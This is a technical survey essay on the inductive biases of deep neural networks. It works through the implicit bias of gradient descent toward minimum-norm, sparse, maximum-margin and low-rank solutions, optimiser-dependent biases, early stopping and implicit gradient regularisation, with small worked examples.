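# Inductive biases in deep networks: which solutions training prefers and why the preferences are hard to identify

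## What an inductive bias is and why the training data do not settle the model

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure choose one solution over another when both fit the training data. Every method that learns from examples has one, because many rules fit any finite set of examples but disagree about other cases. Inductive bias is especially important in deep neural networks, which can usually fit their training data in a vast number of ways, because no one specifies which of these training should produce.

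### Networks, training and generalisation

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are written θ. A loss L(θ) measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. This method is called gradient descent, and each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples, which takes less computation and adds some noise.

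Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and gradient. In their view, a theory is hard to develop because architecture, data, loss and update rule interact nonlinearly across a very large number of dimensions.

A network fits its training data when its outputs match the training labels. It generalises when it also does well on inputs outside the training set. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) present the standard formal framework, which assumes that training and new examples are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. The empirical error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong, the true risk is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two.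 In practice, researchers estimate the true risk on a held-out test set.

An ordinary test uses new inputs from the same source as the training data. A good score on it is much weaker evidence of how a model will handle out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes 100 training runs of one language model on a task about how two sentences relate. The resulting models performed similarly on the ordinary test, but their accuracy ranged from 4% to 76% on one category of a second test, which probes the handling of syntax. This situation, in which one training setup yields models that score alike on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere, is usually called underspecification.

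### No learning without a bias

The classic definition comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 called a bias "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from how well each fits the training examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition in their 1995 survey of methods for selecting biases. Implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, is the part of the inductive bias that comes from the training procedure without any penalty in the loss.

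Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use a small counting argument to explain why a learner must have a bias. Take functions from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to those same numbers, and suppose we observe that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8, and 11 goes to 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) that agree with all three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible value at 0. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But f₂(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with arithmetic modulo 19, fits the observations just as well and gives 9. A learner that starts by assigning equal probability to every function ends by assigning equal probability to all nineteen values at 0, and the same is true at the other fifteen unobserved inputs.

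This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. The best-known version is David Wolpert's from 1996. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) restate it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all possible two-class problems. Past experience alone cannot supply a bias either. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a learner that has already seen many complete problems, and the next problem is as undetermined as the value at 0 was, unless the learner began with some expectation about how problems resemble one another.

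The no free lunch theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it averages over problems that nobody meets in practice. Wolpert's later *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, both indexed by the set of possible target functions. Roughly, performance measures how well the learner's preferences match the functions that actually occur. Goldblum and colleagues argue that these functions tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given object. A string of a million zeros has a short program, but a string of a million coin flips almost certainly does not, since at most about one bit string in half a million can be shortened by even 20 bits. Nearly all uniformly random datasets are therefore incompressible,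 whereas Goldblum and colleagues could compress the labels of real image datasets and of most of the tabular datasets they tried. A preference for compressible labellings can thus improve performance on many real problems at once.

The simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for image classification but a handicap on some other tasks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) varied the bias by learning new activation functions, the small nonlinear functions inside each layer, to replace the standard ReLU, max(0, z). For image classification, the learned activations barely improved on ReLU, and some resembled a smooth variant already in wide use. When networks instead had to predict the class of the same images as a number on a scale (7 for a handwritten 7), the learned activations gave clear gains, and the networks that used them computed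 more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap.

### Networks that can memorise noise

An older account of generalisation would make much of this unnecessary. If a network could express only a small class of functions, it would be unlikely to score well on enough training data by luck, so a good score could be trusted. Capacity is the term for how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary data.

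In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this account directly. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, without changing the networks or the training settings. The labels no longer had any relation to the images, but the networks still fitted them. The table gives accuracies in per cent for runs without explicit regularisers, the standard methods for reducing overfitting.

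| Network | Weights | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Test accuracy on random labels is necessarily at chance. Training took longer than on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input features each. These networks were overparametrised, meaning they had more weights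 than they needed to fit the data. A setting of the weights that fits every training example is called an interpolating solution, and overparametrised networks have a great many of them.

Regularisers improve generalisation, but most of it remains without them, so they do not make the older account work. Trained on true labels, Small Inception reached 89.05% test accuracy with random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights), and 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet the difference was larger, 77.84% against 59.80%, but even the lower figure is far above chance, which is 0.1%.

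Capacity alone cannot explain these results, since the same network generalises on one set of labels and fails on the other. Sterkenburg and colleagues also reject the explanation that SGD reaches only a small part of what the architecture can express, because training error on random labels would then have been high. The remaining explanation is that training prefers some interpolating solutions over others, and that this preference happens to suit real images. The experiment gives strong reason to think that such a preference exists but almost no information about what it is.

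### Hard restrictions and soft preferences

An inductive bias can rule out some functions entirely, as a straight-line model rules out curves whatever the data look like, or it can leave every function available and favour some over others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the second kind a soft inductive bias and illustrates it with a high-order polynomial, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … . Training minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ², where γ is greater than 1. The penalty weights the coefficients of higher powers more heavily, so the fit uses low powers as far as possible and adds high ones when the data require them.

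Wilson says that such a model will prefer a straight line when the data lie on one, which is nearly right. Suppose the data are the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the model allows powers up to x², and γ = 10. Among the curves through both points, the penalty is lowest at w₁ = 10/11 and w₂ = 1/11. This curve is almost a line, but it bends slightly because a squared penalty adds little for a small weight on the x² term. The value of γ sets how strongly the model prefers lower powers. Wilson compared second-order, fifteenth-order and penalised fifteenth-order polynomials on three problems with varying amounts of data. The penalised one did as well as or better than the others throughout.

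Soft preferences matter most when many different solutions fit the data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) shows this with another set of polynomial fits, which vary the degree and a parameter that controls the inductive bias. The best achievable test error did not depend on the bias parameter when the polynomial had few coefficients. It did depend on it when there were more coefficients than the data required, although a wide range of settings worked about equally well.

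### Where the bias comes from

In a polynomial with a penalty, the bias is a formula on the page. In a deep network several things contribute to it:

- the architecture, meaning how the layers connect and which activation functions they use;
- the initial weights;
- the optimiser, including its step size and batch size;
- explicit penalties such as weight decay;
- the form in which the data arrive, and any earlier training on other data.

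An ordinary image network has as much of a prior as a hand-built symbolic system, but the prior is spread across many design choices, "with no single object to point at" (*Exactness at Inference*, 2026).

These sources can also substitute for one another. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, trained 430 models of four architectures with meta-learning, a procedure that searches for initial weights (and learning rates) from which a network learns new tasks quickly. In one task, the networks had to infer a logical rule about simple objects from five examples, given either as images or as strings of bits. From random initial weights, average accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 63.5% to 73.4%, depending on architecture and data format. From meta-learned weights, it ranged from 82.3% to 85.8%, so most of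 the apparent effect of architecture had disappeared. Architecture still mattered, since the architectures that did well from random weights also tended to benefit more from meta-learning, and all of them failed badly on tasks far from their earlier training. Even so, findings about networks trained from scratch may not apply to networks that have already had extensive training. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the same point about language models, whose pretraining can leave them with quite different biases from those of a newly initialized network.

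### Simple by which measure

Researchers often summarise the bias of deep networks as a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions. This description is vague without a measure of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity is the most general measure, but no algorithm can compute it, so researchers use substitutes such as the size of a compressed file, which gives an upper bound. Teney and colleagues use total variation, which is how much a network's output rises and falls in total along a straight path between two training inputs. Other researchers count how often the output changes when one part of the input changes.

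Measures of complexity can disagree completely about the same function. A very short program can report whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. But the output flips whenever any single bit changes, so the function is as complex as a function can be when complexity is measured by sensitivity to such changes. Program length also depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any set of preferences counts as a preference for simplicity under a code that gives the favoured functions short names.

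Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a whole class of models to a small generalisation gap, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model. Saying that networks generalise because training favours simple functions therefore assumes that functions simple in that sense are the right ones for the data. Wilson disagrees and holds that generalisation bounds known for decades already explain the success of large networks.

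### The identification problem

Suppose a learner receives the three pairs from the counting example and returns f₁(x) = x. It may always return the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data, or it may always return the fitting function with the shortest program. Both hypotheses predict f₁, so this result cannot distinguish them. We could distinguish them by training the learner on data from f₃(x) = 10⌊x/10⌋, which rounds down to a multiple of ten. This function has a short program, but low-degree polynomials fit it poorly.

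Identifying an inductive bias is difficult in the same way. Researchers see a few trained models, and many candidate biases predict those models equally well but differ on inputs that nobody has tested. The no-free-lunch argument applies to biases too, because a bias is itself a rule that maps training sets to solutions, and each trained model is a single observation of that rule.

Even a minimal test loss does not determine how a model behaves on inputs outside the training distribution. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings follow two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule. Such prompts never occur in the training distribution, so neither the training loss nor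 the test loss constrains how a model completes them. The trained model nonetheless made the counts match in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 runs. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with an extra loss term, one on data meant to encourage matching and one on data meant to spoil it. Both reached the same minimal test loss, but their rates of matching were very different. The 43.7% must therefore come from the inductive bias, but several accounts of the bias could explain that figure.

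Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure the bias directly from the weights. At the end of training the loss often still has some slope. They treat the weights as if a hidden penalty were holding them in place against that slope, and they estimate which mixture of candidate penalties would balance it. The method recovers penalties that the experimenters added themselves. With unknown penalties, the identification problem reappears because the estimate of how much each candidate contributes becomes unstable when two of them push the weights in nearly the same direction. Rudoler and colleagues check an estimate by retraining with the estimated penalty in place of the feature under study, such as early stopping, and seeing whether they get the same weights. Even when they do, the two procedures are equivalent only on the training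 set, and the original training need not have worked through that penalty.

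## Theorems about which solution gradient descent reaches in simple models

In a few simple models nobody has to infer the inductive bias from trained networks, because mathematicians can solve the training equations and prove which interpolating solution comes out. One small example shows most of the effects. Take a linear model with two weights and a single training example, with input x = (1, 2) and target 5. To fit it, the weights must satisfy

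w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

The weight pairs (5, 0), (0, 2.5), (1, 2) and (−95, 50) all fit the training data perfectly, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 5, 0, 1 and −95.

### The shortest solution

The gradient of the squared loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2), which is always a multiple of (1, 2). Gradient descent that starts at (0, 0) therefore stays on the line through the origin and (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), halving the error at each step and converging to (1, 2).

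This is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, √(w₁² + w₂²), because the path of the weights meets the line of solutions at a right angle. Its norm is about 2.24, against 2.5 for (0, 2.5) and 5 for (5, 0). The loss has no term for the norm, so the preference comes from the starting point and the directions in which the weights can move. If training starts at (3, 0) instead, it ends at (3.4, 0.8), the solution nearest to that starting point.

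The argument carries over to any number of weights and examples. Each update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the part of w perpendicular to all of them keeps its initial value. As long as training converges, momentum and random batches don't change the solution it reaches, because their updates are also weighted sums of the training inputs.

### The same model written with squares

We can also write each weight as wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and train the u's and v's. The model can still express exactly the same functions. If every u and v starts at the same number α, both w's start at zero whatever α is. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) analyzed the training of this model in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. It is a simple case of a diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own hidden units and there is no nonlinear activation.

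The calculation uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Let r = 5 − w₁ − 2w₂ be the error that remains at a given time. By the chain rule,

duᵢ/dt = 2r xᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = −2r xᵢvᵢ.

Each u therefore grows exponentially and each v shrinks exponentially. If s stands for four times the total error accumulated over training, s = 4∫r dt, then uᵢ = α·exp(sxᵢ/2) and vᵢ = α·exp(−sxᵢ/2). Squaring and subtracting gives

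wᵢ = 2α² · sinh(s·xᵢ).

Only one value of s makes w₁ + 2w₂ equal 5, so we do not need to compute the integral. The table shows the results.

| Starting value α | w₁ | w₂ | \|w₁\| + \|w₂\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.42 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 | 2.51 |

A large α gives the same answer as ordinary gradient descent. A small α gives nearly (0, 2.5), which is sparse (most weights are zero, or here one of two) and has the smallest possible ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values). Every row has the same data, loss, set of available functions and initial function.

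The reason lies in how fast each weight moves. The product uᵢvᵢ stays equal to α² throughout training, and from this it follows that

dwᵢ/dt = 4√(wᵢ² + 4α⁴) · r · xᵢ.

When α is large, the square root is close to 2α² for both weights, so this is ordinary gradient descent run at a higher speed. When α is small, the square root is soon about |wᵢ|, and each weight grows in proportion to its own size. The second weight has the larger input, so its exponential growth rate is twice that of the first. By the time the second weight has removed the error, the first has hardly grown.

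Woodworth and colleagues prove that for every α, if gradient flow fits the data, it reaches the solution that minimises the penalty α²·Σq(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2). For small z, q behaves like z²/4, which gives the Euclidean norm. For large z, it behaves like |z|·log|z|, which gives the ℓ1 norm in the limit. In the limits of large and small α, training finds the solution whose u's and v's are closest to their starting values, but at intermediate α it does not.

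Getting close to the sparse solution can require an exponentially small α. In the example, w₁ shrinks in proportion to α because one input is twice the other. If the equation were w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 5, the two weights would grow at nearly equal rates, and α = 0.01 would give about (1.30, 3.36), still far from the sparse solution (0, 4.55). Woodworth and colleagues show that a polynomially small α is enough for networks with D ≥ 3 layers, where wᵢ = uᵢᴰ − vᵢᴰ.

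### Lazy and rich regimes

With α = 10, training moves u₂ from 10 to 10.05 and v₂ from 10 to 9.95. The weights move so little that the output is almost a linear function of the changes in u and v, and its gradient with respect to each weight hardly changes. The model in effect fits a linear combination of fixed features, which are these gradients. This is the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime because the inner products of the gradients for pairs of inputs form a fixed function, the tangent kernel, which determines what the model learns. With α = 0.01, u₂ grows by a factor of about 158 and the features change with it, which is called the rich regime.

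Large networks can also be "lazy", meaning that their weights barely move during training. *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent* (Min, MacDonald and Vidal, 2024) reviews proofs that this happens in the limit of infinite width, given a suitable random initialisation. With squared loss, the trained network then makes the same predictions as regression with a kernel that depends only on the architecture and the distribution of initial weights. This is a very complete account of an inductive bias, but it describes networks that do not learn useful features and that, as Min and colleagues note, generalise poorly in practice.

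Whether the rich regime helps depends on the problem. If only k of d input features affect the target, the ℓ1 solution generalises from on the order of k·log d examples, whereas the minimum-norm solution needs on the order of d. For ten relevant features out of 10,000, that is roughly a hundred examples against ten thousand, ignoring constants. But if the true weights in the two-weight example were (1, 2), the large starting value would be better.

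Woodworth and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and multiplied the standard initial weights by various values of α. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy. Test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more, which is close to the 2.7% they got by training only the output layer on random, frozen features. A deeper convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. In all these experiments, the standard initialisation, α = 1, lay just outside the lazy regime.

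This seems to place standard networks in the intermediate range, where even the two-weight model has a rather odd penalty, so I would not read it as evidence that they minimise something like an ℓ1 norm. There is also a practical reason to stay in that range, because the point where all weights are zero is a saddle point. The gradient vanishes there, so training that starts very near it makes slow progress at first.

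### Classification and the maximum margin

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−m), or its version for many classes, cross-entropy. The score m = y(w·x), with the label y equal to +1 or −1, is positive when the classifier is right. The loss shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every example right, lengthening w always reduces the loss further, so w grows without limit during training. Only the direction of w affects the predictions, and many directions separate the classes.

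The margin of a direction is the smallest score of any training example when w has length 1. This is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if some linear classifier separates the data, gradient descent with a small enough fixed step converges to the direction with the largest margin. This is the direction of ŵ, the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1.

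Suppose x = (1, 2) is an example with label +1. For large scores the logistic loss is almost exactly e^−m, so use that instead. Starting from zero, w stays on the line c·(1, 2), and dc/dt = e^(−5c), which gives

w = (0.2, 0.4) · log(1 + 5t).

The vector (0.2, 0.4) is the shortest one with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, as the theorem requires. If we add a second positive example at (3, 3), its score under (0.2, 0.4) is 1.8, so as w grows its contribution to the gradient falls like t^−1.8, while the first example's falls like 1/t. In the long run, the second example has no influence on the direction. The general proof uses the same fact: because the loss has an exponential tail, only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, keep any weight in the gradient. A direction built entirely from support vectors satisfies the conditions for the maximum margin.

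Because w grows without limit in classification, the starting point eventually becomes negligible, unlike in the regression example, where it determined the answer.

The loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction typically falls only like 1/log t, so halving the gap means squaring the number of steps. Nacson, Savarese and colleagues proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that, for linear models with exponential loss, step sizes that grow as the gradient vanishes improve the rate to log t/√t. They also showed that losses with much heavier tails do not lead to the maximum margin.

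Slow growth of the margin may explain why validation loss sometimes rises while validation error falls. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, which looks like overfitting, but the validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. In the linear theory, both happen together because the direction of w improves slightly while its growing length makes the remaining mistakes more confident, which raises the loss. The network is not linear, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

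### Deeper networks and KKT points

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by cᴸ for some fixed L. A ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms (constants added inside a layer) is homogeneous. The normalised margin of such a network is the smallest score divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ, where θ denotes the weights. Once the loss is low enough that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases under gradient flow.

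Lyu and Li also showed that any direction the weights converge to is the direction of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of minimising ½‖θ‖² while giving every training example a score of at least 1. At a KKT point, θ is a sum of the gradients of the scores with non-negative coefficients, and only examples with a score of exactly 1 can have non-zero coefficients. So, to first order, no small change in the weights shortens θ without pushing some score below 1.

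This condition is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A KKT point is like a point of zero gradient in an unconstrained minimisation problem, which may be a saddle point. For the two-weight model written with squares, the problem is to minimise ½(u₁² + v₁² + u₂² + v₂²) subject to u₁² − v₁² + 2(u₂² − v₂²) ≥ 1. One KKT point has u₁ = 1 and everything else zero. It is not even a local optimum, because moving a little weight from u₁ to u₂ satisfies the constraint with a smaller objective. The true optimum has u₂² = ½ and everything else zero. Gradient flow still ends up in the direction of the first point if u₂ starts at exactly zero, because the gradient with respect to u₂ is then zero and u₂ never changes.

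Random initialisation avoids that particular accident but not all of them. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, constructed a dataset on which a two-layer ReLU network, started at random, has a positive probability of converging to a direction that is not locally optimal. They found the following pattern:

- In fully connected linear networks of any depth, the KKT point that gradient flow reaches is a global optimum.
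- In two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, it is a local optimum if every hidden unit receives a non-zero input on every training example, but it need not be a global one.
- In networks with shared weights, such as convolutional networks, even that assumption does not guarantee a local optimum.

Most modern networks are not homogeneous. A residual connection, for example, adds a layer's input to its output. A simple case is ab·x + b·x, where multiplying both weights by c multiplies the first term by c² and the second by c, so the second term matters less as the weights grow. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem for near-homogeneous networks, roughly those whose departure from exact scaling becomes negligible for large weights. These include networks with residual connections and many smooth activation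 functions. Once training brings the loss below a threshold that depends on how far the network is from homogeneous, a normalised margin increases almost steadily, the weights converge in direction, and the limit is again a KKT point. The theorem therefore applies to much more realistic architectures, but its conclusion is still weak because a KKT point need not maximise the margin.

### Low-rank solutions

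The sparse bias of the squared weights has a counterpart for matrices. Suppose gradient descent trains two factors U and V so that their product UVᵀ matches a few linear measurements of an unknown matrix W, such as some of its entries. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent, starting very close to zero and taking tiny steps, finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the measurements. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs along different directions, and the rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Penalising the nuclear norm favours low rank in the same way that penalising the ℓ1 norm favours sparsity.

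The conjecture has been proved for measurement matrices that commute. One example is the equation W₁₁ + 2W₂₂ = 5, whose solution of smallest nuclear norm has 0 and 2.5 on its diagonal and therefore has rank one. The conjecture fails in general, but gradient descent does tend towards low-rank solutions, for reasons that are partly understood.

In 2019, Arora and colleagues showed that if N factors start out balanced, meaning that neighbouring factors match in size, each singular value σ of their product changes at a speed proportional to σ^(2−2/N). With one factor, the speed does not depend on σ. With two, it is proportional to σ, as in the squared-weight model, and with more factors, larger singular values have an even greater advantage.

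The simplest case has an exact solution. Min and colleagues consider a symmetric target matrix Y with no negative eigenvalues, fitted by W = UUᵀ, where U starts at a small multiple √α of the identity matrix. Each singular value of W stays near zero for a time of about log(1/α)/(2σ), then rises quickly to its final value σ. If α is one in a million and the final singular values are 3 and 1, the first is halfway up at time 2.5 and the second at time 6.9. At time 4.5 they are about 3.00 and 0.008, so W is nearly the best rank-one approximation of Y. When gradient flow trains W directly, both singular values rise at the same relative rate, so W is never close to that rank-one approximation.

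In that case the measurements reveal all of Y, so the low rank is only temporary. The bias changes the final solution when measurements are missing. Woodworth and colleagues generated 10-by-10 matrices of rank one, revealed 60 of the 100 entries, and trained factors with k columns and random initial entries of variance α². When α²k was well below 1, training came close to the smallest nuclear norm and recovered the hidden entries. When it was well above 1, the predictions for the hidden entries stayed at their initial values. Adding columns to the factors therefore pushes training towards the lazy regime unless the initial weights shrink to compensate.

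A low-rank bias is not always good for generalisation. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied a deep linear model of classification with cross-entropy and no explicit penalty. Trained classifiers often end in neural collapse, where the average features of the classes are as far apart in angle as possible, which takes K − 1 dimensions for K classes. Garrod and colleagues prove that with three extra layers and four or more classes, neural collapse is still a local optimum of the margin problem but no longer the global one.

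This is because a low-rank matrix of a given overall size concentrates that size in fewer, larger singular values, which remain larger after repeated multiplication. With ten classes, four extra layers and weights of the same size, a rank-two arrangement gives outputs with about twenty times the norm of those under neural collapse. The classes are closer together in angle, so the model is more confident but separates the classes less well, and Garrod and colleagues suggest that it may generalise worse. They also prove that random initialisation in a sufficiently wide network steers early training towards neural collapse, which may be why low-rank arrangements are uncommon in practice.

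### Adam, Muon and other norms

These results all concern gradient descent, and other optimisers favour different solutions. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. Sign descent is an idealised version in which every weight moves by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. On w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, sign descent starting from zero moves along (1, 1) to (1.67, 1.67). This is the solution with the smallest ℓ∞ norm, meaning that its largest weight is as small as possible.

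For linear classifiers, the corresponding theorem defines the margin with a norm that depends on the optimiser, rather than the Euclidean norm. Soudry and colleagues found in an experiment that Adam had not converged to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction after two million epochs, on data where gradient descent behaved as predicted. Chenyang Zhang, Difan Zou and Yuan Cao later proved, in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024), that Adam converges to the maximum ℓ∞ margin under suitable decreasing learning rates. Their proof omits the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid division by zero. The constant matters in the very long run because the gradients shrink towards zero, and once they are much smaller than the constant, Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum.

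Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, averages recent gradients into a matrix and then sets all its non-zero singular values to approximately 1. Chen Fan, Mark Schmidt and Christos Thrampoulidis proved in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) that, for linear classifiers with several classes, Muon maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. This preference differs from the low-rank bias of factorised models. When a 2×2 matrix must satisfy W₁₁ + 2W₂₂ = 5, an idealised Muon that starts from zero reaches a full-rank diagonal matrix with W₁₁ = W₂₂ ≈ 1.67, whereas gradient flow on factors that start small reaches a matrix of nearly rank one.

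### What separates these models from networks in use

The exact results for regression need special architectures. The argument for the squared weights works because the speed of each wᵢ depends only on wᵢ and α, so we can derive a penalty from the equation of motion. Min and colleagues point out that very few network structures have this property. The margin theorems apply to a much larger class of networks, but they describe the size of the weights, not the function the network computes. Weight size and function are closely related in a linear model, but Soudry and colleagues note that many different solutions in a nonlinear network can share the same maximum margin and weight norm. Some further bias must then determine which of these solutions training reaches.

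Training in practice also differs from the procedure in the theorems. Most of the proofs assume steps that are infinitely small, or at least small enough for the loss to fall steadily, but Min and colleagues report that practical learning rates are often far larger. Many training runs also use weight decay, which explicitly favors small weights and stops them from growing without limit. The margin theorems apply only once the model fits every training example. Language models normally finish pretraining long before that point, and they may not be able to reach it.

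Even when all the assumptions hold, training may not get close to the limit in practice. Suppose the squared-weight model with α = 10 is trained to classify x = (1, 2) as positive, using the exponential loss. The formula wᵢ = 2α²·sinh(s·xᵢ) still applies, but now s grows forever, and the ratio w₁/w₂ = 1/(2·cosh s) tends to zero. The limiting direction is therefore sparse for every α. However, by the time w₁ has fallen to a tenth of w₂, the two weights are about 980 and 9,800, and the loss is below 10^−8900. At any loss a computer could reach in ordinary arithmetic, the weights still point almost exactly along (1, 2), as they do in the lazy regime.

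## Whether the preference can be written as a penalty

In the exactly solvable regression models, a penalty describes the inductive bias. Linear regression from zero picks the interpolating solution with the smallest norm, and the squared-weight model minimises a penalty that depends on α. If deep networks worked the same way, a single function R(θ) would predict which solution training reaches on any dataset. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) states the ideal for regression, which is that whenever gradient flow converges to zero loss, it reaches a point that minimises R among all points with zero loss. If training stops before reaching zero loss, we can ask instead whether the trained weights minimise L + R.

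Some restriction on R is necessary, because otherwise a penalty always exists. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, give a trivial example in which R is defined for each dataset as 0 at the weights that training reaches and 1 everywhere else. We can't use this R to predict the outcome of training, because we have to train the model to find it.

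### Early stopping

Practitioners often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares early stopping in linear regression with ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the mean squared error. Both methods shrink the ordinary least-squares solution towards zero, by a separate factor along each principal direction of the inputs. Along a direction where the inputs have mean square s, gradient flow from zero reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the least-squares value by time t, while ridge regression gives a fraction s/(s + λ).

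The two fractions are similar when λ = 1/t, but no single λ makes them equal in every direction. A quadratic penalty can reproduce early stopping exactly, but its coefficient must be s/(e^(st) − 1), which differs between directions. The table shows this for t = 1 and λ = 1.

| Mean square s | Fraction fitted, early stopping | Fraction fitted, ridge | Exact penalty coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.0005 |
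| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.582 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.951 |

Early stopping therefore hardly penalises directions in which the inputs vary a lot. Its accuracy differs only modestly from that of ridge. Ali and colleagues prove that with λ = 1/t, the early-stopped weights have an expected squared error at most 1.69 times that of ridge, whatever the inputs. When both methods use their best setting, the ratio is at most 1.22, averaged over true weights that favour no direction.

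### Finite steps

Gradient descent with a finite step size η also behaves approximately as if the loss had an extra term. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, show that it follows gradient flow on the modified loss

L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖²

more closely than gradient flow on L itself. To see why, write g for the gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by −ηg. Gradient flow for a time η moves them by −ηg + (η²/2)Hg, plus smaller terms, because the gradient changes along the way. We want a slightly different flow, with velocity −g + ηf, that lands where gradient descent does. Its movement over time η is −ηg + η²f + (η²/2)Hg, again ignoring smaller terms, so f must be −½Hg. Since the gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, this correction is the downhill direction of ¼‖g‖², which gives the formula.

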